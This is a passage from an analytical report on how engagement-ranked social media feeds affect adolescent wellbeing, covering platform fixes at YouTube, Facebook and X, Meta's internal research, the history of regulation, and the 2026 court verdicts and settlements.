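| Surveys of daily use | Heavy and light users | Earlier unhappiness, bullying, lost sleep, messaging |
| Spread of fast internet | Places that got it earlier or later | Games, films, pornography, the local economy |
| Facebook's arrival at colleges | Colleges with and without Facebook | Comparison with other students, but not a ranked feed, which Facebook did not yet have |
| Experiments on cutting use | People who cut back or quit and people who did not | Expectations, what people did instead, every other feature of the apps |

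The timing also counts against ranking as the main cause of the early decline. Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016. By then, adolescent depression had already risen in many countries, and smartphones, photo sharing and constant messaging had spread. Ranking could still have made things worse later, or on other platforms, but the question of what caused the historical trends is mostly about the arrival of social media as a whole.

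Many of the direct harms have little to do with how the feed ranks posts. A stranger can threaten to publish a boy's photographs, or classmates can bully a girl in disappearing messages, because of who the app lets contact them and what it lets people send. A chronological feed would not prevent this. Companies may have chosen some of these features because they raise engagement, in which case optimizing a proxy would be part of the cause.

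The closest evidence on ranking comes from Latin America. Helliwell and colleagues report that people who use platforms designed for social connection tend to be happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds tend to be less satisfied with their lives. We would expect this pattern if engagement ranking did harm. But the platforms also differ in how much they rely on influencers, and people who are already lonely may prefer watching strangers to messaging friends.

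Lost sleep could connect engagement ranking to depression. In the British survey, adolescents who slept less than seven hours were 2.45 times as likely to be depressed as those who slept longer, and in the Pew survey 45 percent of American teenagers said that social media hurt their sleep. A feed designed to be hard to put down could plausibly keep a teenager up later than a chronological one. Testing this would require comparing bedtimes under the two kinds of feed, because group chats can also keep teenagers awake.

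## What did the platforms do when they saw the harm?

YouTube, Facebook and X have each changed what their ranking systems reward after finding that the old measure promoted the wrong things. These changes test the third and fourth of Christiano's five steps, in which people repair the proxy, but their repairs then fall behind.

### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

In 2011 YouTube's engineers trained its recommender to maximize clicks. Views rose sharply, but Business Insider reports that users often moved quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

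In 2012 YouTube began to favor videos that lengthened a viewer's whole visit. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, while the time people spent watching rose. The drop mattered little to YouTube because it had stopped judging itself by views. It said at the time that more viewing meant happier viewers and more revenue for video makers. It also hoped to compete with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day. The change fixed a real fault and helped the company grow.

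YouTube also had to correct watch time, because people sometimes watch videos they don't value. In the company's 2021 account of its recommendations, a YouTube engineer writes that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given.

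Such predictions can be weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that at one unnamed platform, they typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they explained about 4 percent of the variation. Predictions this weak can still improve the average recommendation, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular viewer will value a particular video.

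YouTube took years to settle on a better measure. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was working on a metric called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work.

### Videos that YouTube recommends less

Surveys can't catch every fault, because a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming the earth is flat. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that misinform people in harmful ways. It expected the change to affect less than 1 percent of videos. To find these videos, YouTube has up to nine people rate each video in a sample, then uses their ratings to train a model that rates the rest.

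By December, YouTube had made more than 30 changes. The company's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* claims that the time Americans spent watching such videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70 percent.

In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked this from outside the company. For 15 months, they collected the videos that YouTube recommended next to the latest uploads from more than a thousand news and information channels. Software then estimated how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory. The share of conspiracy videos fell from a peak of almost 10 percent in late 2018 to a low of 3 percent in mid-2019.

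When the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share of conspiracy videos had rebounded by February 2020 to only 40 percent below its level at the time of the announcement. This doesn't contradict YouTube's figure, because the researchers counted recommendations to a viewer with no history, while YouTube measured real people's watch time. The researchers found few videos on the topics YouTube had named in its announcement, such as the flat earth and miracle cures, but videos about other conspiracy theories were still recommended regularly. The improvement lasted only in part, and it may have been greatest on the topics that had public attention.

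Mozilla's later *YouTube Regrets Report* is harder to interpret. Its volunteers flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching in 2020 and 2021, and 71 percent of their reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. But Faddoul and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70 percent of all viewing on YouTube comes from recommendations. If that was also true of the volunteers, they were about as likely to regret a recommended video as one they had found themselves.

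### Facebook rewards "meaningful" interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would encourage people to interact with friends and family, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for their wellbeing. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

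Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends or strangers. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the new system rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of them counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers.

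In Facebook's tests that August, people spent less time on the platform, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Cunningham and colleagues describe an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and users who had gone without it for six months.

That comparison could not detect a change in what people posted, since both groups saw posts by the same publishers and politicians. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to raise the negative share of its posts from half to 80 percent. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, and BuzzFeed wanted its traffic back. Facebook's data scientists had no such motive, and found that misinformation,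 toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Staff then had to correct the earlier fix. The "angry" reaction had counted for five likes, and posts that attracted it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. When the company cut its weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The Cato Institute points out that every emoji reaction had the same weight, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This is a fair objection to the claim that the formula mainly promoted anger, but removing the weight on "angry" still improved what people saw.

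Another part of the formula promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced this promotion for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but put the MSI metric first. After their meeting, Stepanov wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

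There is also some evidence that repairs fell behind because the system was too complex. Facebook tried to demote bad posts by halving their scores, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and still reached the top of the feed after being halved. A former employee, James Barnes, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the 2018 change might backfire. But once staff had found the cause of a problem, they could often fix it by changing one weight, which is much easier than the repairs Christiano has in mind.

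### X adjusts its reply predictor

X's ranking had a similar fault in how it counted replies. On 18 August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that predicted replies had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait (posts designed to provoke). In July, X had therefore given predicted replies "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports his claim that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

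The boost works indirectly, by moving friends' posts up the feed and pushing down posts by strangers, which Bier evidently thought were the main source of the trouble. The size of the boost is unclear. The code that X published in August adds 15 to a reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes a friend's predicted reply count four times as much.

Bier did not say how X had identified ragebait or over what period it had measured the fall, and X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. An Engadget reporter said his own feed suggested no such fall. Epstein and colleagues collected their data on X's feed in autumn 2024, so their study can't test the change.

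The only figures from outside X come from one user's feed. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi found that accounts he followed made up 37 percent of the first 300 items after a July change that favored mutual followers, up from 27 percent. The share from strangers fell from 73 to 63 percent. If all ragebait came from strangers and their posts stayed as provocative as before, that shift would cut ragebait by about 14 percent. A tenfold reduction would also require X to choose very different posts from strangers. Researchers could measure the change in ragebait by repeating the 2024 study with new volunteers.

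### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

A repair can also feed the system it is meant to restrain. In spring 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to bed, which *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* analyzes as a randomized experiment. It appears to have gone wrong as follows:

1. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.
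2. For a random tenth of users, the platform added a fixed bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until one of them appeared in the user's feed.
3. Some viewers turned out to like celebrity videos, which the recommender had rarely shown them, and it learned from their response.
4. After the campaign, it showed them more games, anime and celebrity entertainment, and a smaller share of news, cars and books. They watched more of what it recommended.

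During the campaign week, the treated group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 percent more time on it overall. The effect on total use disappeared after about six weeks, but night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Only 18 percent of the treated group saw a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference in night use between the groups, seeing one nearly doubled a person's night use. That is a surprisingly large effect for one video among the roughly 400 the platform shows a typical user each day.

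The randomization is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but the researchers had to infer why. The categories most related to celebrity entertainment gained most in recommendations, as their explanation predicts. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. But viewers also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, which could mean better recommendations or a stronger attachment to the app. The researchers expected the feed to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

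Nobody measured how well people slept or whether they were glad of the new videos. Still, a campaign to reduce late-night use had increased it. This is a better example of Christiano's fourth step than anything in the Facebook documents. The staff's idea was sensible, but it failed because of how the recommender learned. A fairly simple remedy might have worked, such as excluding responses to the campaign from the training data or putting the reminder outside the feed.

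### When a better proxy pays

Some repairs reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Facebook removed many of the penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. In both cases, a two-week test would probably have favored the version with lower long-term engagement.

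Cunningham and colleagues collected these results after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They conclude that adding measures of quality to the ranking often increases retention, meaning how many people keep coming back. Several of them work for platforms, and much of the evidence they discussed is private. Retention is also a proxy, but the finding gives companies a commercial reason to make repairs, which counts against the idea that the market will always block them.

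Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether it predicted users would say a post was "worth your time," and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. The wording of such questions strongly affects the answers, and a company can choose it to get the result it wants. Former employees say that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

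Another approach, called bridging-based ranking, favors content that people approve of across a divide. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which users of X write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. Leaving out terms for the average rating and for generous raters, the model behind it is:

rating = note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates each rater's viewpoint and each note's helpfulness and slant from the ratings themselves, and publishes notes whose helpfulness is high enough. Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. The 90 all approve of note A and the ten all reject it, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. Note B has the approval of 70 percent of each group, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.7 and a slant of zero. Note B therefore ranks higher on helpfulness than note A, despite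 having fewer supporters.

Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes chosen by bridging, which favors content that both sides welcome, scored better for helpfulness and for correcting false information. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 also found that content was of much higher quality when it engaged a politically diverse audience. These results cover only notes and comments, so they don't show whether a whole feed ranked by bridging would keep its users. A true post that only one side welcomes would do badly in such a feed.

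### Controls, teen accounts and time limits

Platforms also offer tools that users have to turn on themselves, but many people don't know about them or don't use them. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44 percent did not know YouTube had a "Not interested" button. An internal Meta document from 2021 found that only 0.72 percent of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts, but 35 percent left it hidden when that was the default. Hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent and had no effect on general wellbeing.

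Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024. By default, these accounts are private, limit who can message the user, and mute notifications overnight. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked with academic researchers and campaign groups to test 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that eight worked fully and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta rejected the findings as misleading. Even tools that work may have narrow benefits. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers, but that improving general wellbeing was much harder.

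Time limits vary in how much they reduce use. TikTok gives teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they can pass by entering a code. According to internal documents that NPR described in October 2024, the tool reduced teenagers' average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The adults in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment cut their use by far more, but they had set the limits themselves.

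### Which repairs lasted?

There is no public evidence that a company in any of these cases kept a fix that permanently lowered the measure it cared about most. YouTube accepted fewer views to gain watch time, and Facebook accepted less time spent to gain comments and daily users. Facebook detected no loss when it dropped the weight on angry reactions. YouTube had little to lose by demoting borderline videos, since they made up less than 1 percent of viewing and many advertisers refused to appear beside them.

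After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. This went further than the change that Zuckerberg had been unwilling to extend the year before. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking the feed, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The policy lasted until January 2025, when Meta announced that it would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, and rank them partly by what people like and view. Zuckerberg said users wanted to see this content again.

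## How long did society take to notice and act?

Meta could drop its limits on political posts in 2025 because it had adopted them voluntarily. By then, Facebook's feed was more than eighteen years old, and no U.S. federal law governed how a company ranks posts.

Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006. Kessler (2026) describes it as a response to a year in which growth and time on the site had stalled. Some users objected immediately. According to Fortune (2016), more than a million people joined a group demanding that Facebook turn it off, and about 10 percent of users threatened to leave or boycott the site. But they mostly disliked how visible it made their activity to others. Nobody was yet complaining about ranking for engagement, so society's delay is better measured from 2009, when Facebook began ordering the feed by popularity by default.

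### From the first ranked feed to the first verdicts

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Facebook launches News Feed | Deployment |
| October 2009 | Facebook makes ranking by popularity the default | Deployment |
| February 2013 | Tristan Harris, then at Google, circulates a presentation urging colleagues to respect users' attention | Internal warning |
| May 2016 | Harris, who has left Google, publishes an essay on how technology exploits people's psychological weaknesses | Public criticism |
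| Summer 2017 | A Facebook intern writes a research note titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" | Internal warning |
| November 2017 | Former Facebook executives Sean Parker and Chamath Palihapitiya criticize its effects on users | Public criticism |
| September–October 2021 | The *Wall Street Journal* publishes the Facebook Files, and their source, Frances Haugen, testifies to the Senate | Public evidence |
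| March 2022 | China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect | Binding rule |
| August 2023 | The European Union's Digital Services Act starts to bind the largest platforms | Binding rule |
| December 2025 | Australia's minimum age of 16 takes effect | Age limit |
| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta, and the Los Angeles jury also finds against Google | Verdicts |

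Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July 2026, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. The dates give these lags:

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by popularity | The intern's note | Nearly 8 years |
| The intern's note | The Facebook Files | About 4 years |
| The Facebook Files | EU rules | About 2 years |
| The Facebook Files | Australia's age limit | 4 years 3 months |
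| The Facebook Files | First jury verdicts | 4½ years |
| Ranking by popularity | First jury verdicts | 16 years 5 months |

The second lag overstates how long the public was unaware of the problem. Harris had made his case a year before the intern wrote his note, and Parker and Palihapitiya spoke out a few months after it, but the public did not have the companies' own figures until 2021. The two years between the Facebook Files and the EU rules also do not measure how long regulators took to respond, because the European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020, before the leak. China also published its draft before the leak, in August 2021.

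Nominal age limits existed before Australia's. An American privacy law in force since 2000 requires parental consent before a website collects data from a child under 13, so most platforms set 13 as their minimum age but enforced it loosely. The plaintiff in Los Angeles testified that she joined YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 without any age check, according to The News International's *Addictive by design*.

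### What Meta knew, and when

The most detailed account of Meta's internal research is *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the brief that also described Project Mercury. It quotes hundreds of documents and depositions that the school districts' lawyers chose to support their case. Some are opinions, such as a chat in which one Meta researcher called Instagram a drug. The surveys are better evidence because Meta designed them to find out how common a problem was.

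The intern and his supervisors used the 1,300 responses to his survey to estimate that nearly 200,000 people could be called addicted. Facebook had two billion users at the time, so if the estimate covered all of them, about one in 10,000 was addicted. The intern asked to meet Adam Mosseri, then head of the feed, but Mosseri turned him down. It would be hard to blame Mosseri much on this evidence alone.

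The later surveys were much larger. In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and classed 3.1 percent as having severe "problematic use" and 55 percent as having mild problems. Staff sent the results to Mark Zuckerberg. Meta then published research giving 3.1 percent as an upper bound for problematic use, which the districts call false because it leaves out the mild cases. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries put problematic use at 12.5 percent, four times the published figure, though the questions and countries differed. By Meta's definition, these people very often felt guilty or out of control and also very often lost sleep, neglected their work or suffered in some similar way. Meta never disclosed the 12.5 percent figure, according to the districts' brief.

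Around the end of 2019, a senior Instagram researcher recommended telling people how the product affects them and giving them more control over it. According to the brief, Meta did not follow the advice. Someone at Meta also raised the concern, in an internal document the brief does not date, that "sophisticated reinforcement learning" (training software on users' later behavior) might worsen addiction to Facebook and Instagram.

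Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal research before she left. According to Haidt and Rausch, one in three teenage girls in the best-known study said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22 percent said it improved their body image. Haugen argues in *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of her testimony, that Facebook repeatedly put profit before safety and that almost nobody outside the company could check its claims about itself.

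On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, Arturo Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other executives with similar concerns. Béjar ran Facebook's safety engineering until 2015 and returned as a consultant in 2019. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he recounts telling them that 24.4 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Researchers later revised this figure to the 13 percent mentioned earlier. Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer, expressed sympathy, Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Zuckerberg never replied.

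Meta disputes the picture these documents give. Its head of safety told senators in 2021 that the research was "not a bombshell". Its spokesman Andy Stone said the court filings rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and that Meta has listened to parents and made real changes for over a decade (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*). At the Los Angeles trial, Meta and Google pointed to parental controls and restrictions on teenagers' accounts (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*).

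The surveys show that by 2019 Meta had good reason to think that millions of people felt unable to control their use. They rely on people's own accounts of their problems and the causes, and cannot show how much of the trouble came from ranking. Whether Meta deceived the public is a separate question. In a case brought by state attorneys general, the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* notes that neither side had yet told the judge which statements were allegedly deceptive.

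### Why it took so long

The harm was spread across many users, and little of it led to content being removed. Béjar reported that 51 percent of Instagram users had a bad experience in a given week, that 1 percent of those reported it, and that 2 percent of the reports led to the content's removal. That is about one removal for every 5,000 users who had a bad experience. Many of these experiences were probably trivial, but a count of removals would miss the serious ones too. Béjar's earlier work had found that well over 90 percent of the problems people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders.

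Outsiders struggled to get data held by the companies. In August 2021 Senator Richard Blumenthal and another senator asked Facebook whether its research had ever found that its products could harm teenagers' mental health. Blumenthal said Facebook refused to answer (Tech Policy Press, *Senate Hearing on Social Media and Teen Mental Health*). Haugen contrasted this with filtered cigarettes, which independent scientists could buy and test. Courts were slow to open the files too. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Meta opposed unsealing its documents. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 plaintiffs complained that Meta had handed over more than 73,841 documents months after the deadline.

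**Scientific disagreement.** After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single ..." (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). This is convenient for Meta, but many independent researchers would agree with it. Research is also much slower than product development. In autumn 2020, Allcott and colleagues measured how quitting Facebook affected people's mood, and they published the result in 2025. In the meantime, Facebook had twice changed how it ranked political posts.

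Section 230, an American law from 1996, generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In February 2025 a federal appeals court held that it also covers ranking, because arranging posts is part of publishing them. The plaintiff, whose father was a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, had argued that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalize the killer. The lawyers in Los Angeles avoided Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps instead of their content. The Washington Times (2023) reported that legal experts thought the school districts' lawsuits were unlikely to succeed.

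**Lobbying.** In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, opposed the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed it, fearing censorship, so industry lobbying can explain only part of the delay. Companies also sought allies outside Congress. Internal documents in the districts' brief show that Meta paid the National PTA, an association of parents and teachers, $110,000 in 2018 and valued this kind of partner as a "public validator".

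**Dependence on the service.** Facebook kept its feed after the 2006 protests and continued to grow. In late 2019, its researchers interviewed 24 people with problematic use. Most had deleted the app or deactivated their accounts at least once, but none had found a full solution. Bursztyn and colleagues' study of students shows why people who want a platform to disappear may still not leave it. Legislators who want to restrict a platform also have to face voters who use it every day.

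Some of the delay came from inside the companies. Before 2015, Béjar's team built a tool that asked teenagers what had happened and how they felt, then offered specific help. At first 11 percent of users aged 13 and 14 completed its questions, and after much revision 82 percent did. When Béjar came back in 2019, the tool was gone, and nobody on the Instagram team he joined knew about the earlier work. The tool had worked, and it disappeared through neglect rather than the complexity that Christiano describes.

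The districts' brief also contains an example of the fifth step that fits Christiano's account better than lobbying does. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook researcher, testified that the advertising system was showing new mothers ads likely to make them feel bad about their bodies. A colleague had worked on ways to change this but could not get them released, because people would have clicked on fewer ads. Haugen described the same habit more generally, telling senators that at Facebook "the metrics make the decision". She added that letting them do so is itself a decision, for which Zuckerberg is responsible.

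### Tobacco and leaded gasoline

Politicians often compare social media to tobacco. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking strongly to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General confirmed in 1964 that smoking causes it. Cigarette packets first carried a warning in 1966, 16 years after the 1950 studies, and broadcast advertising ended in 1971. The large settlement between the states and the tobacco companies came in 1998, 48 years after the studies.

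Society took longer to act on leaded gasoline, which went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year, several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. A government committee concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, but asked for more research. The industry then paid for most of that research for about forty years. Federal regulators ordered a gradual reduction in 1973, and a full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996, 73 years after the first sale.

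Society responded faster to social media than to either. Less than ten years passed between Harris's essay and the first verdicts. Legislatures and juries acted on much weaker evidence. The 1964 report put an average male smoker's risk of lung cancer at nine to ten times a non-smoker's. The ratio for depression among British girls who used social media heavily was only 2.65, and researchers still dispute how much of that difference social media causes.

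But years are a poor measure of delay when a product spreads this quickly. A girl who joined Instagram at 13 in 2012 was about 27 when the Los Angeles jury reached its verdict, so any help the verdict brings will come after her adolescence.

### Was it reasonable to wait for evidence?

It depends on what the proposed action would have cost. Let p be the probability that feeds do serious harm, H the harm a rule would prevent each year if they do, and C the yearly cost of the rule. If the rule is easy to repeal, acting now is better than waiting when:

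p × H > C

Suppose an age limit would prevent 10 units of harm a year and cost 4, because some teenagers lose friends and support online. It is worth adopting only if p is above 40 percent. A rule that makes companies publish their surveys might prevent just 1 unit but cost 0.1, so it is worth adopting once p passes 10 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

In 2017 there was little evidence to support an age limit. Nobody had yet published a large experiment on quitting Facebook, and the one that Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues published in 2020 covered adults. As late as 2023 the National Academies advised against strict age limits. A legislator who waited until then was following respectable advice, and the small effects in the later experiments suggest that the wait did little harm to the average adult. Teenagers may have been harmed more, but the experiments can't show whether they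 were.

There was much less reason to wait before demanding data from the companies. Waiting makes sense when better evidence is coming, but much of that evidence could come only from the companies, and nothing required them to provide it. The history of leaded gasoline shows how long such a lack of evidence can last when an industry controls the research into its own product.

Some harms, such as adults sending sexual messages to 13-year-olds, can be recognized without a long causal study. Béjar told the Senate that in September 2023, two years after his email, he could still find no way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as an unwanted sexual advance. He proposed that companies give teenagers a button for this and publish the share of teenagers who had received such advances every quarter. He did not think this would noticeably reduce Meta's profits.

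## What have courts and legislatures done?

To make social media feeds safer, courts and legislatures can change what the ranking optimizes, the interface, who may use the feeds, or how much companies pay for the harm they cause. Most of their actions so far have addressed the last three.

### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 shields websites from lawsuits over their users' posts, so plaintiffs in the current cases argue that the app itself is defective. Infinite scroll removes the stopping point at the bottom of a page, and autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. A user could sue over either feature without objecting to any particular post.

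A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). After a fatal high-speed crash, parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. The court let the suit proceed because the parents blamed a feature that Snap had built, and their claim did not depend on anyone posting a picture with it.

Infinite scroll is a harder case because an endless feed holds attention only if it has content. The companies argue that claims about it are really claims about content, and judges disagree about when that is true. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, held that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds and engagement-promoting algorithms, but she allowed claims over weak parental controls and accounts that are hard to delete. In the Los Angeles state court, by contrast, the plaintiff's lawyers focused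 on infinite scroll and autoplay, ABC News reports. A New Mexico judge ruled against Meta in August 2026, but Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not order changes to its algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay.

The design theory therefore works best for claims about features other than ranking. A lawyer who wants to avoid Section 230 has a reason to say as little as possible about which posts the software chose.

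### One verdict, then settlements

The first case to reach a jury was that of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that using YouTube and Instagram from childhood had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed and run their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jurors took nine days and were not unanimous.

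The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person, Kaley, a much narrower question than whether social media caused the decline in adolescent mental health. The companies blamed her family history, difficulties at home and school, and learning disabilities. One of her former therapists testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood". A jury could accept that evidence without deciding how much of the harm came from the order of the posts, and much of the testimony concerned other features, such as likes, notifications and beauty filters.

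In early June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial or overturn the verdict. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube followed on 13 July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) notes that YouTube had argued at trial that it is not a social media platform, and that both companies repeatedly objected that evidence concerned content rather than design. If an appeals court agrees with that objection, its ruling could weaken the design theory in every similar case in California.

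No other plaintiff in the Los Angeles test cases has reached a verdict. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that the plaintiff R.K.C. settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube before an August trial, then dropped the claims against Meta. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., settled with all four companies, with the last settlement coming two days before opening statements in November. The first school district chosen for trial also settled with every company, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027 (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

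The settlement amounts are confidential, but Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, relays Bloomberg's figures from anonymous sources: $7 million from Meta for two teenagers, and between $2 million and $2.5 million in other settlements. Bloomberg counted about 9,800 pending cases against the four largest companies. At $2 million each, these cases would cost the companies nearly $20 billion, and at $6 million each, about $59 billion. Neither total is a forecast, because the lawyers chose the test cases and many of the others may be weaker.

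Settling also keeps executives from testifying at trial and internal documents from becoming public. Much of what outsiders know about Meta's research came from lawsuits, so a case that ends early may compensate a teenager but leave researchers with less evidence.

### New Mexico and the other states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* explains that jurors found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each. The case was broader than the child exploitation case some reports described. The state did argue that Meta had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children, but jurors punished the company more generally for misleading people about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for the young,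 including for their mental health. Because the violations were for misleading the public, a company with a purely chronological feed could have lost on the same grounds.

In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution reaches families, schools and hospitals. He declared them a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he also required warnings on the platforms and capped use by under-18s at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The cap applies only to children in New Mexico and has no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

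The two penalties total $942 million, or about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion. A different New Mexico case produced a far larger penalty in October, $25 billion, but it concerned Facebook's claims about data privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal that penalty too.

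The most extensive changes came from a settlement. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
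- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- no counts of likes or reactions, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that is not personalized
- an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general

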